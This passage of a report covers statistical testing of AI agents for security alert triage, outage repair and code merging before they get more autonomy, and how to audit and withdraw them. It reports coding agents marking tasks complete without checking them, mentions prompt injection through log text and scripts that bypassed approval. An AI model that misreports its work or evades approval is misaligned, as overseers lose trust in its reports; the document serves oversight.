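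For any other result, the team can calculate a confidence interval. The textbook formula adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this approach for tests of language models, and it works well with thousands of cases. But if an agent gets 20 out of 20 right, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that even with 100 cases, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

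(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact method used earlier to calculate the range for the audit of 500 closures, too wide, but its caution is useful for a release decision. With a one-sided Wilson limit, 268 error-free cases would be enough to conclude that the error rate is below 1%, compared with 299 under Clopper–Pearson. However, an agent with an error rate of exactly 1% would pass the Wilson test 6.8% of the time instead of 5%. Wilson is therefore better for describing a result and Clopper–Pearson for deciding whether an agent passes.

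### Recall depends on the number of attacks

Recall depends only on the cases that called for the action. The agent in Microsoft's phishing trial scored 100% recall on 93 emails, but only 11 of them were malicious. An agent with a true recall of 76% would catch all 11 about 5% of the time, so the perfect score can't rule out a recall that low. Bono writes that Microsoft measured both precision and recall at close to 80% on large random samples.

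Luck alone probably doesn't explain the difference. An agent with 80% recall would catch all 11 malicious emails about 9% of the time. If it also had 80% precision, it would raise about two false alarms on the other 82 emails on average, and none about 11% of the time. It would catch every malicious email without a false alarm only about 1% of the time, so these emails may have been easier than most.

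*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) reports perfect precision and recall for a triage agent on six synthetic alerts. Fixed rules had a recall of 75% on the same alerts, which suggests that four of the alerts were attacks and that the agent caught one more than the rules did. Catching four out of four is compatible with a true recall of 47%. The test shows that such an agent is feasible, as it was meant to, but it can't support the paper's further conclusion that such agents can reduce missed detections.

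Even a large test can measure the miss rate imprecisely if it includes few actions that should be blocked. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code's permission checker missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and the 95% Wilson interval for that rate runs from 9% to 30%. The checker also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and the interval for that false-alarm rate is only 0.3% to 0.5% if the actions were independent. The set of overstepping actions is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to notice and label it.

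In the running example, 2% of alerts are attacks. To show a miss rate below 5%, the agent must catch 59 out of 59 attacks, and a random sample would need about 2,950 alerts to include that many. To show a miss rate below 1%, it must catch 299 out of 299, which would require about 15,000 alerts, or a month and a half of the entire queue.

If the team only wants to estimate recall, it can audit closed alerts, where about one in 475 is a missed attack. Finding 16 missed attacks would put recall between 85% and 94%, but would take about 7,600 reviews. At 500 reviews a month, that is 15 months, and both the agent and the attacks will probably have changed by then. Testing the agent on past attacks and seeded cases is much quicker, but it only measures recall for attacks like those.

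### Alerts that come in groups

All these calculations assume independent cases. If one incident sets off ten alerts and the agent misunderstands the incident, it may get all ten wrong. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry the same information:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of alerts, m is the number per incident, and ρ is the correlation between results within an incident. ρ is 0 if the agent's errors are unrelated and 1 if the agent always gets either every alert in an incident right or every one wrong. With 300 alerts in incidents of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 300 / 5.5, or about 55. If the agent makes no errors on the 300 alerts, the team can claim an error rate below about 5%. To claim a rate below 1%, the team would need about 165 incidents, or 1,650 alerts, again with no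 errors.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this reasoning on published benchmarks. One of them generates its maths problems from templates, each of which produces many variants. When 100 problems were drawn from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws. When 100 problems were drawn from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 independent problems.

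The correlation can be much lower. On a benchmark of coding tasks, Qiu found a typical correlation of about 0.03 between tasks from the same software project. A team therefore has to measure it, and Qiu recommends doing so with results from earlier systems or a pilot test. If neither exists, the cautious choice is to count each incident as one case. Thirty incidents without an error would then show an error rate below 9.5%.

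Even a large test needs this correction. For a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error tripled after allowing for questions that shared a passage, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

Correlation between cases is most severe a problem when they all come from one source. In ALERT-BENCH's main test, all 225 attack alerts belong to one staged campaign, and AIDA missed seven of them. Treating the alerts as independent gives an interval from 1.5% to 6.3% for its miss rate. But if the correlation within a campaign (ρ) is 0.5, the 225 alerts provide about as much information as two independent ones, and adding more from the same campaign would never raise that above two, because the limit is 1/ρ.

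No one can estimate the differences between campaigns from a single campaign. When Qiu took all 40 coding tasks from one software project and calculated intervals by resampling whole projects, the intervals never contained the true score. Tsegai and colleagues tested AIDA on two of the eight attack scenarios in the Austrian dataset and note that the same procedure would work on the other six. A team would learn more from running those six than from adding alerts from the first two, though all eight come from the same institute's test networks.

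SIR-Bench has a milder version of the problem. If results for cases from the same incident pattern had a correlation of 0.5, its 794 cases from 129 patterns would give about as much information as 220 independent cases. The variation between runs that Begimher and colleagues report doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 129 patterns.

### Repeated runs

Miller separates the uncertainty due to which cases are in the test from the uncertainty due to variation in the agent's answers to the same case. Repeating the test reduces only the second. In one of Miller's examples, the agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across cases. Running each of 100 such cases ten times would leave about as much uncertainty as running 250 cases once, and no number of repeats would leave less than running 300 cases once. A team should therefore average the runs for each case and use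 the number of cases as the sample size.

Repeats are still necessary because one run can be misleading. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks with identical settings. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results still varied when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was set to zero. Results on a single task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another.

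*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against reporting the best run. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs will be about 2.3 points above the agent's average. Fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting their average avoids this bias.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for release, in which each case is run three to five times and passes only if the agent succeeds every time. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on average but only 15.5% in all five attempts. The rule works well for finding cases that the agent gets right only sometimes, but like pass@k, it doesn't measure how often the agent is right in a single attempt.

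### Testing many actions at once

Suppose a team tests 20 action classes, each with 299 independent cases, and releases every class in which the agent makes no errors. If the true error rate in every class is exactly 1%, each class has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 20 classes then has to pass at 0.25%, which requires 597 error-free cases instead of 299. With the fifty groups that PagerDuty uses for code changes, each group would need 688. The number per group rises slowly, but the total is over 34,000, so merging similar groups may be the only practical option.

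*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called fixed-sequence testing, which needs fewer cases. The team lists the classes in order before seeing any results, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. It then needs 299 cases per class and still has at most a 5% chance of releasing any class that it shouldn't. But if the third class on the list fails, the team can't release the fourth, however well the agent did on it, so the safest classes should come first.

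### Checking until the agent passes

A team that plans 299 cases and finds one error may be tempted to continue to 473, where the rules allow one error. An agent with a 1% error rate would then have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it gets a second try. If the team also continues to 628 cases after a second error, the chance rises to 9.3%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that ordinary confidence intervals hold only when the number of cases is fixed in advance.

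Sequential tests let a team check the results after every case. In one version, the team keeps a running score that starts at 1. To test for an error rate below 1%, it multiplies the score by 0.999 / 0.99 after each correct action and by 0.001 / 0.01 after each wrong one. Each ratio is the probability of that result at a 0.1% error rate divided by its probability at a 1% error rate. The agent passes if the score reaches 20.

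This works because of Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) presents as the basis for such tests. If the true error rate is 1% or more, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the team checks it. An agent that makes no errors passes after 332 cases, only 33 more than in the fixed test. Each error adds about 255 cases to the number needed to pass.

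Some sequential methods need far more cases. The bound in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) would require about 32,300 error-free cases to show the same 1% limit, because it doesn't account for how little the number of errors varies when errors are rare.

The cases also have to arrive in random order. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) stresses this assumption for its own stopping method. If the easy alerts come first, the agent may pass before it reaches a hard one. The paper notes that Inspect, a widely used testing tool, doesn't shuffle cases by default.

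Changing the agent after a failure creates a different problem, because each new version could pass by luck, even with new cases and a new score. If a team tries 14 versions, each with a true error rate of 1% and a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. To keep the overall chance below 5%, the team can allow a 2.5% chance of passing by luck for the first version, 1.25% for the second, and so on, halving each time. The first version then needs 368 error-free cases and the second needs 437.

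### Choosing a confidence threshold

Many agents attach a confidence score to each decision, and a team may let the agent close alerts alone only when the score is above a threshold. Suppose experts label 1,200 independent closures and the team wants an error rate below 1%. The last column shows how often an agent with a true error rate of 1% would make that few errors.

| Threshold | Closures above it | Errors | Chance of so few errors at 1% |
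|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 0 | 1.8% |
| 0.95 | 700 | 2 | 2.9% |
| 0.90 | 900 | 5 | 11.4% |
| 0.80 | 1,200 | 5 | 2.0% |

The team wants to use a threshold of 0.80, which lets the agent close the most alerts and has a figure below 5%. But the team looked at four thresholds, so the chance that at least one would pass by luck was greater than 5%. The Bonferroni correction lowers the limit for each threshold's figure to 1.25%, which is 5% divided by four, and none of the four figures is below that.

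The learn-then-test method of Angelopoulos and colleagues applies fixed-sequence testing here. The team starts with the strictest threshold, where errors should be rarest, and works down. Thresholds 0.99 and 0.95 pass and 0.90 fails, so the team stops and can use 0.95 but not 0.80, which it never tested.

A simpler option is to choose the threshold on the development set and test it once on fresh cases. This takes more labels, but people can see that it is fair without understanding the statistics. Either way, the result holds only while new alerts resemble the labelled ones.

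Researchers can make the same mistake when they tune a scoring method. To decide whether an agent's finding matched an expert's, Begimher and colleagues tried many similarity thresholds and kept the one that agreed best with human labels. They reported 91.3% agreement on those same labels. Agreement on new labels would probably be lower, though perhaps only slightly, since they tuned only one number.

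### Cases needed, and disasters too rare to count

The table gives the number of cases needed to show, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is below a target. For precision, a case is an action the agent took. For recall, a case is a situation that called for the action, such as a real attack, and the error rate is the share of those situations in which the agent failed to act.

| Target error rate | No errors | One error allowed | Two errors allowed | No errors, 20 classes tested together | No errors, incidents of ten alerts (ρ = 0.5) |
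|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 57 | 160 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 117 | 330 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 597 | 1,650 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,258 | 1,196 | 3,290 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 5,989 | 16,480 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 | 59,912 | 164,760 |

The fifth column gives the number for each class, and the last is approximate.

Even the bottom row is not enough for errors that must never happen. The agent in the running example closes 9,500 alerts a month, so an error rate of 0.01% would still mean about one wrong closure a month. Suppose the team wants to be 95% confident that the chance of a disastrous closure in the next year is at most 5%. It would need about 6.7 million closures without a disaster, or 58 years of work. A busier agent would collect cases faster but would also have more chances to cause a disaster, so it would still need 58 years.

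An attacker can also try again. If an agent wrongly closes 0.1% of the alerts from one kind of attack, an intruder who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines a related problem in tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task. If the agent fails every test, that is evidence about single attempts, but the risk after release comes from a long series of them. How fast that risk grows depends on how much progress is lost when an attempt fails.

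The test cases also have to resemble the ones the agent will meet later. An agent that has never seen a corrupted backup may have a perfect record and still delete the last good copy when it first encounters one. If a single such error would be unacceptable, the organisation has to make the action impossible, for example by denying the agent permission to delete backups.

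## Deciding which actions to release, and when to withdraw them

Removing the agent's permission works for a few actions, such as deleting backups. For most others, people could keep checking everything the agent does, and the organisation has to decide whether the checks are worth the money. In the running example, catching one missed attack costs more than fifty times as much in one group of closed alerts as in another.

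### What it costs to catch a missed attack

Suppose reviewing a closed alert takes an analyst ten minutes and costs $10. Reviewing all 9,500 closures would cost $95,000 a month and take about ten full-time analysts. The closures contain 20 missed attacks. Analysts working alone catch 80% of attacks in this queue, so they would find 16 of the 20, at about $5,900 each.

As before, 500 of the closures are doubtful, for example because the agent's searches found nothing, and these contain 15 of the 20 missed attacks. Splitting the closures gives very different costs:

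| Closures | Missed attacks | Attacks a review would find | Cost of the review | Cost per attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,500 | 20 | 16 | $95,000 | $5,900 |
| 500 doubtful | 15 | 12 | $5,000 | $420 |
| Other 9,000 | 5 | 4 | $90,000 | $22,500 |

Suppose a missed attack costs the organisation $10,000 on average, and that catching it in review prevents the whole loss. Reviewing the doubtful closures costs $5,000 and prevents $120,000 of losses, while reviewing the other 9,000 costs $90,000 and prevents $40,000. The organisation should therefore keep reviewing the doubtful closures and let the agent close the other 9,000 alone. Reviewing everything would also prevent more than it costs, $160,000 against $95,000, but it would save less overall. The recommendation holds for any average loss between $420 and $22,500. Above that range, people should review everything, and below it, the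 agent can close both groups alone.

The same reasoning gives a limit on the error rate for any action class:

highest acceptable error rate = cost of one review / (share of errors that reviewers catch × loss per error)

If a review costs $10 and catches 80% of wrong closures, and each wrong closure loses $10,000, reviewing saves more than it costs when more than 0.125% of closures, or one in 800, are wrong. The doubtful closures are above that limit, at 3%, and the others are below it, at 0.056%.

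The calculation should use the catch rate that reviewers achieve in practice. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict rejected it only 54% of the time. At that rate, each attack found among the 9,000 would cost about $33,000, and the limit would rise to 0.185%. Poor reviewing therefore makes release look more attractive, although improving the reviews might be the better choice.

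Even the script that closes every alert would meet this limit in a queue where only 0.01% of alerts are attacks, so a team also needs a limit on the miss rate.

The loss per error is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. If 99 missed attacks in 100 cost $1,000 each and one costs $901,000, the average is $10,000, but none of the attacks costs close to that. If the team can tell which alerts concern the systems that could cause the largest loss, it should put those alerts in a separate class. No realistic test could show that the agent meets the limit for that class, about one error in 72,000, so people should keep reviewing those alerts.

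The team also doesn't know that the 9,000 closures contain exactly five missed attacks. If it audited 500 of them and found none, there could still be 67 among the 9,000. Reviewing them all would then cost about $1,700 per attack found, which is well worth paying to avoid a $10,000 loss.

The last months of full review can provide much better evidence. If analysts review the 9,000 without seeing the agent's verdicts, they should find about four attacks. After allowing for the 20% they overlook, the upper 95% limit on the error rate would be 0.127%, just too high for release. If they find eight attacks over two months, the limit falls to 0.10%, which is low enough.

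### From suggesting to acting alone

Google defines five levels of autonomy for its outage agents:

| Level | What the software does | What people do | What it takes to reach the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | At most, monitors the systems | Everything else | Nothing |
| L1, assisted | Investigates and suggests a cause | Choose the fix and carry it out | Investigation tools that engineers use |
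| L2, partial | Proposes a fix and carries it out after approval | Approve each fix | Confidence in the proposals, and a safe way to carry them out |
| L3, high | Chooses and carries out fixes in well-defined situations | Handle new kinds of outage | High precision and reliability, and strong safety controls |
| L4, full | Handles the whole outage, trying another fix if the first fails | Keep the power to stop it | The ability to resolve complex outages in several steps |

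Google regards the step from L2 to L3 as critical because the agent then makes changes without anyone approving them at the time. To advance, an agent needs a sustained and statistically significant success rate against labels that experts have checked. Google gives no figure for that rate or for the number of cases, so an agent that is right only 60% of the time could qualify, since that rate can be significantly better than chance.

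The same agent can have different levels of autonomy for different actions. AI Operator, Google's outage agent, needs approval for critical operations but fixes minor incidents alone. Before any fix goes ahead, separate software does a trial run, confirms that the incident is still open and checks for conflicting changes. If the risk looks too high, the software requests an engineer's approval, even if the agent normally acts alone. For example, moving traffic away from part of the network may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous when regional traffic peaks.

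Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, based on whether the user operates the agent, collaborates with it, advises it, approves its actions or only observes. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A developer can require a capable agent to ask before every step, or let a weaker one work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. Therefore, even when a test score is high enough to release an action, the developer can still choose to require approval.

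An agent's official level of autonomy may also differ from its real one. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose classifying agents by what reviewers do. If reviewers approve proposals by reflex, the agent counts as one level more autonomous than its settings imply. Signs of this in the log include very short approval times, few edits and few rejections. The paper also suggests planting wrong proposals to see how many the reviewers catch. By this classification, an agent is already close to acting alone if its users approve commands as readily as the testers in Anthropic's study did.

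### Thresholds based on approval rates

PagerDuty plans to let agents merge code without review, one group of changes at a time. A group becomes eligible when it has enough examples and the share of its changes that people approve without asking for revisions exceeds the group's threshold. People review any change that no policy covers. PagerDuty hasn't published the thresholds or the number of examples it will require. In July 2026, the system was still collecting evidence and made no merge decisions.

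To choose which groups to automate first, the company used the timing of engineers' commits (saved steps in the work) to estimate how long they spent on each change. About 97% of changes took less than a working day, and more than half took less than an hour. The estimate leaves out research and discussion, so the real times are longer. Multiplying time by frequency shows where automation would save the most work, but PagerDuty considers risk separately.

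A common rule of thumb is that an agent is ready for more autonomy when people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* traces the figure to a practitioner's article that reports no measurement to support it.

The rule would be far too lenient for the running example. If people rejected 5% of 9,500 closures as wrong, the agent would make 475 mistakes a month, whereas the 0.125% limit allows about 12. For draft replies that an employee edits anyway, 95% might be stricter than necessary. The rule also sets no minimum number of cases. After 19 approvals out of 20, the true approval rate could be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%.

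Approval rates are more informative if the record includes every proposal, even those rejected or left to expire, and any changes reviewers made. For example, if an agent always searches the wrong time period and a reviewer always corrects it before approving the search, the agent's approval rate will be 100%, but it would get every search wrong if it worked alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends comparing approvals with later outcomes. If unmodified approvals and rollbacks are both rising, reviewers have probably become less careful, and the agent should not get more autonomy.

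### Three standards for release

A fixed error limit, such as 0.125%, is the easiest standard to apply. A team can set it before testing starts, work out how many test cases it needs, and say clearly at the end whether the agent met the limit. If the team derives the limit from costs, it can also explain why the limit isn't 1% or 0.01%.

But a fixed limit can keep a worse process in place. Suppose an organisation won't release any agent that misses more than 5% of attacks. It would reject the agent in the running example, which misses 10%, and keep relying on analysts who miss 20%.

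An alternative is to require the agent to do at least as well as the people it replaces. Anthropic, for example, made Claude Code's automatic permission checker the default because it blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. The comparison also shows what releasing the agent would change. If nobody reads half of the alerts today, an agent that closes those alerts replaces no one, and even a mediocre agent may find attacks that would otherwise be missed.

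The comparison has to include both kinds of error. In the running example, the agent misses 20 fewer attacks than the analysts but raises 320 false alarms, while the analysts raise none. The agent is the better choice only if a missed attack costs more than 16 times as much as a false alarm. At $10 per false alarm, a missed attack has to cost more than $160, which it easily does.

A stronger objection is that the people's own recall may be low. Suppose analysts investigate 45% of alerts, chosen at random, and recognise 80% of the attacks they see. They catch 36% of all attacks, so an agent that catches 40% would pass despite missing 120 of the 200. That agent might still be an improvement, but the organisation should ask whether it could do better by having the agent sort the alerts so that analysts can investigate the most suspicious ones.

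An agent can also be riskier than a person with the same error rate. Ten analysts make different mistakes, whereas an agent that misreads one kind of log may do so every time. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) writes that organisations can trust employees with wide powers partly because of supervision, professional duties and the threat of losing their jobs. An employee may also decline to do something they have permission to do because it seems wrong in the circumstances. Some of these safeguards have software equivalents, such as requiring a second approval, but the threat of losing a job doesn't. These are reasons to hold an agent to a higher standard than a person, as PagerDuty does for code, but they don't establish how much higher it should be. A team that sets it far higher will often end up keeping the less accurate option.

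A third standard is to always require approval for irreversible or far-reaching actions, however good the agent's record. The argument is that no realistic record could be good enough. In the running example, it would take 58 years of clean closures to show that a disaster in the next year is unlikely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise argues that an agent can't earn more autonomy when serious failures are too rare to measure in the time available, even if every observed outcome has been good.

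Hsu and colleagues rank twelve kinds of action mainly by how hard they are to reverse. Reading data and drafting text come first, while moving money, filing reports with regulators and changing access rights come near the end. Judging by the action alone, they consider an agent that reads data without supervision less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for someone to approve with one click.

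Because permanent approval takes only one click, people can approve an action without checking it carefully. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, so permanent approval probably won't protect much unless people see few requests. The delay can also cause harm. If an intruder is copying files, waiting 20 minutes for someone to approve disconnecting the computer may be worse than disconnecting it by mistake. Sometimes permanent approval is unnecessary because the action can be made reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days.

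These standards work best on different actions. Always requiring approval makes sense for the few actions whose worst outcome the organisation couldn't repair. For the rest, a team can require an error rate below the cost-based limit and a miss rate no higher than that of the people now doing the work. The agent in the running example meets both requirements for the 9,000 ordinary closures.

### Proposals for earning autonomy

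International guidance on AI agents in 2026 adopted the idea that people should relax approval requirements for an agent only as it proves reliable. Deciding how good an agent's record must be is harder, and researchers have done little to test the proposed answers.

*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes evidence requirements for five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. For example, several agents may build on each other's work without step-by-step approval only if at least 95% of the tasks they mark as complete were independently checked after the last edit. An agent loses its level automatically if its results fall below the requirement.

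Khan and K S also measured how often such checks happen now. In 45 sessions of real work, a coding agent edited files and then marked 322 tasks as complete. Only 136 of these (42%) had been checked after the last edit. The sessions all came from one developer using one product, and the software counted any check that ran, even if it failed. The study shows that the requirement would be hard to meet, but it does not show that meeting it would reduce failures.

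Shajari proposes tying a released agent's permissions to the conditions it was tested in. When those conditions no longer hold, the agent loses some permissions, even if the agent itself hasn't changed. For example, a trading agent tested in calm markets might need approval for every order during a crash.

The system gives each new set of permissions a version number. Suppose the agent gets clearance for an order under version 41, and the order is still waiting when a market disruption reduces the agent's limits and creates version 42. The system then rejects the order, and the agent has to request clearance again. Shajari tested a trading prototype in controlled scenarios with a simulated broker, and it rejected outdated orders as intended. Shajari has also drafted a version for security operations, but the evaluation doesn't cover it.

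Hsu and colleagues propose a signed profile for each agent, stating what the agent may do, how independently, where, and under which safeguards. The institution could write the profile from its own documents, test the agent itself, or pay an independent assessor to run the tests. A failed safety requirement would block the profile even if average performance was high. Feng and colleagues similarly suggest that an outside body certify an agent's level of autonomy. Neither proposal comes with evidence that certified agents do better in live work.

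### When old evidence no longer applies

An agent's good record at restarting servers is weak evidence that it can replace passwords safely, because the two actions require different information. A failed restart can usually be repeated, but an error in replacing a password can lock engineers out of the systems they need to fix it.

A new model can invalidate a record even if the model is better in general. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave Claude Code's permission checker a stronger model, the checker wrongly blocked nearly six times as many permitted actions as before. Changes to an agent's instructions, tools or search history can have similar effects.

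The limit on an agent's error rate has to be lower when its permissions are wider, because each error can do far more damage even if errors are no more frequent. An agent with read-only access to a test system may misread a log and write a bad summary. If it had an administrator's password for the live system, the same misreading could lead it to shut down a service.

Hsu and colleagues separate changes that cancel an agent's profile from those that require only some tests to be repeated and those that have no effect. For an agent that closes alerts, a team could use rules like these:

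| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent gets a new kind of action | Start that action in approval mode and collect new evidence |
| The model or its instructions change | Return to approval mode until the new version passes a test |
| The agent gets wider permissions | Recalculate the error limit and retest every action they affect |
| Someone removes a safeguard | Stop the actions that relied on it |
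| The organisation adds a detection rule or a computer system | Treat the new alerts as a separate class |

Repeating every test after each update would be expensive. To show from scratch that its error rate is below 0.125%, the agent in the running example would need about 2,400 ordinary closures without an error, and it would pass such a test only about a quarter of the time. It is cheaper to run the old and new versions on the same alerts and have experts review only those on which they disagree. If the versions disagree on 150 alerts, the review costs $1,500 and shows how many more or fewer attacks the new version misses. Attacks that both versions miss don't affect this difference. The result covers only the kinds of attack found in the alerts on which both versions were run.

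Evidence can also become outdated because attackers respond to the agent. An intruder who learns that the agent closes alerts about routine software updates can disguise an attack as an update. The intruder may need only a few harmless attempts to learn this, by seeing which ones get a response. Attackers can also write instructions into text that the agent will read, such as a file name in a log. Google lists this technique, called prompt injection, among the dangers of using AI in its live systems.

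Suppose intruders adapt in this way and the 9,000 ordinary closures contain 25 missed attacks a month instead of five. Reviewing them all would then find 20 attacks at a cost of $4,500 each. If each missed attack costs $10,000, the review would save money and the release would no longer make sense. Tests on past attacks wouldn't reveal the change, because those attackers weren't trying to fool this agent. A random audit could reveal it, as long as outsiders can't predict which closures the team will check.

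### What to watch after release

Once people stop reviewing an action, the team stops collecting the approval data that justified its release. Besides checking a sample of the changes that agents merge alone, PagerDuty intends to watch for reversed changes, follow-up corrections, failed deployments and incidents. Like reopened tickets, these events are evidence of failure, but their absence is only weak evidence that the action was correct.

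After AI Operator carries out a fix, it waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears. If it doesn't, the agent investigates again and proposes another fix. This check catches fixes that do nothing, but it can miss a restart that hides a memory leak until the following night, so the team should also count outages that return within a few days. Google also tests the agent every night on recent incidents, which can reveal a harmful change before a new version goes live.

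The share of alerts the agent closes is a useful early sign of change, because measuring it requires no labels. The agent in the running example normally escalates about 500 of 10,000 alerts. If it escalates only 300 one month, either the queue or the agent has changed, and someone should find out which. A steady share is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, since the agent could be escalating different alerts from before.

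The occasional return to full review that PagerDuty suggests wouldn't measure the error rate well. In the running example, one week of it would cover about 2,250 ordinary closures and find about one missed attack. Its main value would be to maintain analysts' skills and show whether the organisation still has enough analysts to take the work back.

### A monthly audit and a rule for withdrawal

After releasing the 9,000 ordinary closures, the team in the running example could do the following every month:

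1. Two experts separately review a random 500 of the 9,000 closures, without seeing the agent's explanations. At $10 per review, this costs $10,000.
2. Analysts continue to review all 500 doubtful closures, which costs $5,000.
3. The team plants 50 attacks in the queue, using a new mix of past attacks with altered details.
4. Software tracks the share of alerts that the agent closes, separately for each detection rule.

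The audit and the review of doubtful closures cost $15,000 a month, compared with $95,000 for reviewing everything.

The team should choose the conditions for withdrawal in advance, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Withdrawing the agent after a single missed attack would be too strict, because even if nothing had changed, the audit would find at least one of the five attacks in about one month in four. A better response to one miss is to search the other closures for similar alerts and move that kind of alert into the doubtful group.

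A reasonable rule is to withdraw the agent if the audit finds two or more missed attacks in one month. The table shows how this would work if experts recognised every attack in the sample:

| Missed attacks among the 9,000 | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding two or more | Average time until withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (as at release) | 25% | 3% | 36 months |
| 25 | 76% | 41% | 2.5 months |
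| 50 | 94% | 77% | 1.3 months |

The rule would cause a needless withdrawal about once every three years, at a cost of roughly $90,000 for each month of extra review. If missed attacks rose from 5 to 50 a month, the extra losses would be about $450,000 a month, so accepting a few false alarms is sensible. However, the rule has only a 41% chance of catching a rise to 25 in any one month. Doubling the audit to 1,000 closures would increase that chance to about 78%, but would also make needless withdrawals more common.

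The planted attacks give a faster warning of a general decline, though not of new kinds of attack. The agent normally catches about 45 of the 50. If the team withdraws it whenever it misses more than ten, the chance of withdrawal in any month is about 1% if the agent still catches 90% of such attacks, and 92% if its recall has fallen to 70%.

An action should be withdrawn without waiting for the monthly figures after certain events, such as an untested change to the model or a missed attack that causes serious damage.

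At PagerDuty, engineering leaders decide whether to withdraw autonomy. They consider poor results, but may also withdraw it for other reasons, such as an important product launch. Khan and K S want withdrawal to be automatic instead. For closing alerts, automatic withdrawal seems better, because withdrawing autonomy needlessly only adds some review work, while a delay lets more attacks through. A person should decide when to restore the agent. For outages, suddenly stopping an agent halfway through a repair could make things worse, so engineers may need to take over first.

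Withdrawal also has to apply to actions already under way. Google's engineers have a "Red Button" that can pause every action in progress, block new ones or remove the agents' power to act without approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an audit of an approval system, which found that some scripts carried on when a required component was missing, so actions could go ahead without approval even though the system appeared to require it. A team should test its own controls by rejecting a harmless action and confirming that it doesn't happen.

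The hardest part of withdrawing the agent may be finding people to take over its work. Reviewing 9,000 closures a month takes more than nine full-time analysts, and an organisation that released the agent to save money may no longer employ them. In that case, withdrawing the agent would leave thousands of alerts with no verdict. To prepare, the organisation could keep enough trained staff to review some of the alerts, arrange outside help, or decide which alerts people would review first.

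The team should also recheck the alerts the agent has already closed. If the audit finds two missed attacks in a sample of 500, the best estimate is 36 missed attacks among the 9,000 alerts closed that month, and some of those intruders may still be inside. Alerts that resemble the two known misses are the best place to start.

Before restoring the agent, the team needs to know why it failed. The corrected version then has to pass a test on new cases, under the stricter limit for repeated attempts.
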